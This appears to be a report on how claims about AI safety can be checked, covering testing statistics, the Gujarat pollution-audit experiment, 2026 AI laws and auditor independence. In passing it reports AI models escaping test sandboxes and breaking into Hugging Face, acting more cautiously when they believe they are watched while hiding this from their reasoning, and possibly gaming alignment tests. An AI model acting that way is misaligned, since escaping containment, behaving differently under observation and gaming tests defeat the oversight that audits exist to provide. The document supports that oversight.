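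Butler and Finelli (1993), working at NASA, reached much the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system meant to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. Running one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Testing faster than real time helps with some slow systems. If a program receives one input a day and each takes a tenth of a second to test, the average time to failure falls from over a million years to 16 months. Flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, so testing them this way would save little time.

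Such software may still be safe. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some very complex products, such as American telephone switches, had turned out to be extremely reliable, though nobody could have known this from testing beforehand. Aviation authorities certified software on how carefully its makers had developed it, without asking for a failure rate. Under more cautious British nuclear guidance, designers could never assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A reactor that needed better than that also needed a separate safety system. A receiver who can't verify a very strong claim can often similarly arrange matters so that a weaker claim is enough.

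### Reading transcripts or trying the door

Suppose that someone had read a random sample of 300 of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic searched in July 2026. The chance of missing all six bad ones is

(1 − 300/141,006)⁶ = 0.987

so the reader would have found nothing about 99 times in 100. An even chance of finding one would have taken some 15,000 transcripts, and a 95 per cent chance about 55,000. By the 3/n rule, 300 clean transcripts would have been compatible with 1,400 bad ones.

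Trying to reach an outside website from inside the test checks directly for an open connection, so the result doesn't depend on how many transcripts anyone reads. The connection was open the whole time, but bad runs were rare because a model had to notice it, go through it and attack something.

Looking for the condition that allows a failure is usually much easier than waiting for the failure. For example, it was possible to discover that the 737 MAX's MCAS flight-control system used one sensor without waiting for a crash. When Anthropic reviewed its internal tests, it found various faults in how they were isolated. Models had used some of these faults but had not compromised anything outside the tests.

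A connection test can prove that a network is open, but not that it is sealed. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face got out through a software flaw that nobody knew about, which a simple connection test would have missed.

### Which check would have caught which case

| Case | Check most likely to have exposed the problem | Check that would probably have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Stalingrad airlift | Asking for tons per day and counting the working planes | Comparing it with Demyansk |
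| Challenger | Asking Boisjoly and Thompson directly | Pointing to 24 successful flights |
| 737 MAX | Asking whether the safety analysis came before or after the redesign | Confirming that Boeing had followed the process |
| Sepsis model | Comparing its scores with the hospital's own records | Asking Epic how accurate it was |
| OpenAI's computing pledge | Asking for a schedule and a monthly count | Asking whether the pledge still stood |
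| "Offline" AI tests | Trying the connection | Asking Anthropic or Irregular |
| Anthropic's risk reports | Asking how often its methods catch a well-hidden fault | Counting the weeks without an incident |

Questioning the person who gave an assurance helps least when they sincerely believe it. Someone who asked Epic about its figure, or Anthropic about its network, would have been reassured but would still have needed to check the figure or the network directly.

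The most widely applicable question is whether the thing tested is the thing delivered. It applies to the sepsis model, whose test patients were not the hospital's patients, to MCAS, which Boeing made four times stronger after analysing it, and to Challenger, where Thiokol's safety margin came from tests at ordinary temperatures. Anyone can ask this question, and the main skill is refusing to accept "more or less" as an answer.

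The risk reports are the hardest assurances to test. If a model might be good at hiding its faults, nobody has another model known to be equally good at hiding them to try the tests on. The best question, whether the tests would detect those faults, may therefore not be answerable yet.

The result of a check also has to reach someone willing to act on it. Zeitzler gave Hitler the right figures for the Stalingrad airlift, but Hitler did not act on them.

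### What checking costs

The most obvious drawback of testing is delay, which ranges from seconds for a connection test to months for a silent trial of a hospital model. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month to look for faults, and it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use. After the July incidents it stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. Both pauses were substantial delays, but the first at least revealed a good deal to fix. It makes sense to start with checks that take an afternoon, since such a check would have caught several of the failures in the table.

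Checking can also sour a relationship. In an experiment published in 2006, Falk and Kosfeld let people in the role of employer either trust a worker or impose a minimum level of effort. Many workers did less when the employer imposed the minimum. Later replications found a weaker effect, and the experiment tested control, which is not quite the same as asking for evidence. Still, a subordinate who is asked for evidence for the first time in ten years will reasonably wonder what has changed. The remedy is to ask everyone every time, just as a shop counts its till every evening, so that no one feels singled out.

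In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that routine checks tend to turn into rituals. Auditors can't examine everything an organisation does, so they examine its system of controls, and the organisation learns to produce the records auditors like to see. The audit then reassures people, even though nobody may have looked at the work itself.

BRE's procedures, for example, required staff to compare a test rig with its drawings. BRE also had forms for recording the components, but the technician told the Inquiry that people did not normally use them. Celotex had supplied no new drawings for its second test, so anyone who compared the rig with the drawings would have seen that they did not match. In a milder case at Anthropic, automatic monitors flagged some faulty training environments, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms and let the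 environments through.

Power did not measure how often audits find real faults, so his argument is a better reason to watch for checks getting worse than to give up checking. When a check has passed everything for years, the work may be good or the checker may not be paying attention, and the record alone can't show which. An organization can find out by planting a fault. For example, a company that tests AI models could leave a connection open on purpose, with nothing harmful on the other end, and see whether the person who signs the form notices.

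## Outside auditors for AI developers

In most industries, the company being audited chooses and pays its own auditor. An auditor who reports bad news may lose the client, and so has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on how much this matters and how to fix it comes from factories in western India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many of its dirtier factories to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution. The rules limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant and let the regulator disqualify anyone who filed false reports. But plants could often buy a report for less than the measurements cost, so some auditors were probably making the numbers up.

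*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different system on 473 plants over two years. About half kept the old arrangement, in which plants paid their auditors about 24,000 rupees. Each of the others got a randomly assigned auditor, whom the researchers paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the cost of a proper audit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the researchers paid the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

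Repeating a fifth of the readings makes cheating risky. An auditor who invented ten readings would have only an 11 per cent chance (0.8¹⁰) that nobody repeated any of them.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke. The repeat visits put the true figure at 59 per cent. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all the pollutants, the results near the end of the experiment were:

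| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings truly within the limit | 56% | 62% |
| Readings that auditors reported as within the limit | 85% | 67% |
| Chance that an auditor passed a reading that was over the limit | 65% | 14% |
| Chance that a pass was true | 66% | 92% |

The last two rows assume that auditors never failed a plant that was within the limit. On that assumption, a pass under the old system raised the regulator's confidence in a reading only from 56 to 66 per cent.

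Some audit firms worked for plants in both groups at once. Because the new system gave them different incentives, these firms reported more pollution at the plants in that system.

Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 per cent according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that effect, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if their readings are capped. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator enforced the limits, since it threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in fewer than 10 per cent of mild violations but in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

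The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher fees alone would have done much, since auditors could have pocketed the money. They also warn that the effect might fade after two years if the people repeating the readings began to collude with the auditors.

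### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson for AI is that an audit needs more than an honest auditor. Someone other than the developer should choose the auditor and set the fee, and a second team should repeat some of the work.

The surprise visits matter too, because plants that knew when their auditor was coming could switch on their filters for the day. AI models may do something similar without their developer's help. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) describes research at the non-profit Transluce in which models gave more cautious answers when they believed they were talking to an AI company's employees. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants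 auditors to sample what models do when they don't think they are being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of ordinary use would not reveal new problems before they happen.

Other parts of the experiment are harder to copy in AI audits. Pollution has a legal limit and a standard method of measurement, so a second reading can expose a false first one. But two teams looking for hidden aims in an AI model might use the same flawed method and reach the same wrong conclusion. Repeating the work would help more with definite claims, such as a claim that a test network has no internet connection.

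Gujarat also had 42 audit firms to choose from in the first year, and each audit took about three days on site. Few organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models, and they may need months to understand how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor has to learn a client's business first. The last difference is that Gujarat's regulator could act on an accurate report by shutting a plant down.

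### Commitments and laws in December 2026

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). The accord creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of oversight: internal controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board.

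The accord itself set no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee. None of these deadlines requires the auditors to complete any work.

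The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the one for the minimum standards, so an auditor hired by then might help to write the standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns against trusting a firm's verdict on controls it helped to design, and notes that the accord does not define who counts as an auditor or what independence means. Desai's own company sells such assessments and would gain from stricter definitions, but the accord does lack them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor or testing method.

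State laws go further on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. They must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A developer must say what part outside evaluators played in its assessments, but the law does not require it to use any.

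New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 and has similar rules. Developers have 72 hours to report incidents to a new office in the state's financial regulator. Summaries of the act conflict on whether it requires audits. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that a developer needs one independent audit when it first becomes large enough for the law to cover it. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls a later Illinois law the first to require outside audits.

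That Illinois law, SB 315, requires annual audits starting in 2028. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the auditor must have expertise in the safety of advanced models and no financial conflicts. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) says the state's emergency agency and attorney general get the full report, but the first article says they get the redacted one. Officials who see only the redacted version will know little more than the public does.

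Developers can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by following its voluntary code of practice. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a safety framework, a report on each of their most capable models and notice of serious incidents. They also agree to use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they have searched and cannot find anyone qualified. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) says that Europe recommends outside evaluation but does not require it.

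| Measure | What the developer discloses | Who receives it | Must an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (voluntary) | Findings about its safety controls | A committee of its own board | Yes, on terms the accord leaves open |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, model reports, serious incidents | The public; incidents go to the state | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same | The public; incidents go to the state | Summaries disagree |
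| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same, plus audit reports | The public and the state | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Safety framework, model reports, serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | Usually, with exceptions |

Illinois has the strongest rule in the table, but it lets developers hire their own auditors, as Gujarat did before the experiment. A ban on financial conflicts may not help much if the auditor hopes to be hired again next year. The penalties are also small. A first violation costs up to $1 million, at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to need an audit.

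The Illinois auditor will mainly judge whether a developer has substantially complied with the act, including the developer's own published framework. A developer could follow a weak framework perfectly and still be unsafe. TechNet, an industry group, raised the opposite concern, telling legislators that auditors would have to make "highly subjective" judgements, according to WTOP News. Both problems would shrink if the law defined more precisely what a safe developer does, but there is no agreed definition yet.

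Federal action may change the rules for auditing AI developers. The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, has a part on independent verification. A Justice Department task force could also challenge state laws in court. Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) lists SB 53 and the RAISE Act as possible targets, although the task force had filed no lawsuits by then.

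### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed audits that would go much further than any of these measures. Auditors would check a company's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, including its security, its decision-making and the models it uses only internally. A narrower audit can miss a great deal. An auditor who tested only Claude Mythos 5, for example, would not have noticed that the network in Irregular's hacking tests was open.

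The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify, on a scale of "AI Assurance Levels", or AALs:

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Possible now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company, usually about one system | Yes, this is the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More private information and fewer of the company's own statements, covering the company more broadly | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
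| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, across all the relevant systems and processes | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet |

Auditors need more access at higher assurance levels. This can include access to the inside of the model, the training process, the company's decision records, staff interviews and figures on who uses its computing power. Such figures would have shown whether OpenAI's safety team was getting the 20 per cent it had been promised. Below AAL-4, a company determined to mislead its auditor might succeed. An AAL-1 audit is therefore much better suited to a company that is mistaken about its own safety than to one that is lying.

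Each finding would list the conditions it depends on and lapse when they no longer held, for instance after a major change to the model. The proposal also includes standard contracts, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between auditing and industry. A separate body would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. The proposal bases this body on the American board that has overseen the auditors of public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Such a body could do for AI what the repeat visits did in Gujarat, provided it redoes some audits instead of reading the paperwork.

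Several of the people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, so their employers might gain work and influence from it. They are also among the few people who know from experience what access an evaluator needs.

### Verify the claims or publish the evidence

Advocates of audits often compare them with accounting. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition expects AI auditors to act like accounting firms, investigating and verifying a developer's safety procedures. The comparison assumes there is something definite to verify, such as a cash balance that an accountant can compare with a bank statement.

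Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too general for auditors to confirm or refute. No settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine its overseers. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests, so an auditor could confirm that the scores are genuine and still learn little about the danger.

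Cotra therefore wants outside evaluators to work more like scientists, forming their own hypotheses about risk and publishing as much of the evidence as they can. She gives three reasons. Companies find it socially and legally difficult to share safety methods privately, so they learn about each other's methods mostly from public documents. Scientists outside the industry could join the argument about standards, and they have less to gain from building AI quickly. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but would not have to accept their judgement on difficult scientific questions.

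This is a good objection to auditing a statement such as "the risk is low", but it is weaker against precise statements. An outsider could have checked in an afternoon whether Anthropic's hacking tests were offline, or whether OpenAI's monitors were running on its tests in July, without any agreed theory of how AI might escape control. False statements of this kind have already led to real break-ins, so verifying such statements would be worthwhile even before the larger questions are settled.

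The proposal by Brundage and colleagues partly answers the objection, because auditors would choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's. But they expect much of the evidence to stay confidential, with a full report going to the board and sometimes the regulator, and a shorter one to everyone else. The public would then have to take the auditor's word for much of what the audit found. Cotra accepts that some secrecy is unavoidable. METR's own report on the Hugging Face break-in described its methods but left out the prompts and code.

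Laws against false statements are easier to enforce when claims are precise. From January 2027, Illinois will ban material misrepresentations about catastrophic risk. A prosecutor could use the ban against a company that said its monitors were running when they were not, but would struggle to prove that a company lied by calling its risk "low".

### Trade secrets and the right to publish

Companies have reason to fear that an auditor might reveal methods competitors could copy or security weaknesses criminals could exploit. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive material to accountants, possible buyers and the specialists they pay to attack their networks. An AI company could let a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive documents on site, or have an AI system summarise material too secret to share. A federal executive order offered similar protection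 in June 2026 when it set up voluntary testing of new models before release. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that the testing comes with rules on confidentiality and intellectual property.

These arrangements may prevent an auditor from carelessly leaking secrets, but they don't determine what the auditor may publish. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with the right to publish their findings. At Anthropic they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams. The company could remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

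Some redaction is justified, since publishing a working method of attack would help only attackers. Chiodo therefore goes too far in telling Krywko that a company which reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, a law professor, makes the better criticism that decisions about what to redact will be political and commercial. Proprietary information is the most worrying category, because almost anything inside an AI company could fall into it. METR's agreement with Anthropic in November let METR say whether its conclusions depended on redacted evidence, so readers could at least tell where they were relying on trust. A stronger rule would let a third party, such as a regulator, decide disputed redactions.

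### Evaluators' time, money and independence

Evaluators are small organisations dealing with very large companies, and they often have little time. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests whether models could help people make biological weapons, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and got four. It had to narrow its assessment. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, independent work often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, said outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

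Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have "all the bargaining power" and that only a law requiring evaluations and specifying how extensive they must be would change this. Illinois will soon meet the first of these two conditions by requiring audits. A company that needs an audit to comply with the law must find someone willing to do it, which gives good evaluators more power to insist on enough time.

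Money from the companies being evaluated could also compromise an auditor's independence, and METR has gone unusually far to avoid this. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from companies for evaluating their models. It also refuses gifts from employees of the leading AI companies, or gifts made at their direction. But it accepts free use of the companies' models, and it has disclosed that this, along with its work on unreleased models, gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them. Although an AI company has no fees to withhold from METR, it can stop inviting METR to evaluate its models, much as a plant in Gujarat could drop an auditor it disliked.

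Relying on donations also limits how much METR can do. Its founder, posting as elizabethbarnes on the Effective Altruism Forum, explained that METR has to compete with the leading AI companies for staff because it needs people who could otherwise work there. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team, which no existing evaluator could come close to providing for every large developer.

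Commercial firms have more staff but also more conflicts of interest. In mid-September Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside the company with access much like an employee's. Accenture already had a separate arrangement to promote Anthropic's products to businesses. According to NPR, neither company addressed the possible conflict in its press release.

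Working inside a company can make auditors less independent even when no money is involved. Chiodo says auditors need to talk to people above all, because a million documents are as useless as none. He also says that auditors who have a desk and go to the staff drinks on Friday will find it hard to criticise their new friends. Both points are probably right, so the remedy is to rotate auditors while still letting them work on site. In Gujarat, better incentives made the same audit firms more truthful, which gives some grounds for optimism, but those auditors visited for a few days a year and had little chance to make friends with staff.

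METR's policy will not be enough once audits become compulsory. Donors are unlikely to pay for a full yearly audit of every large developer, so from 2028 the developers will probably pay most of the bill, directly or indirectly. When Gujarat extended its reforms across the state in 2015, it kept plants from choosing their auditors by charging each plant a fixed fee and having software pick the auditor at random. Illinois could have its developers pay into a fund and let a state agency choose from a list of accredited auditors, perhaps for two or three years at a time. The list would be short at first, and the agency would need staff who could tell a good audit from a bad one.
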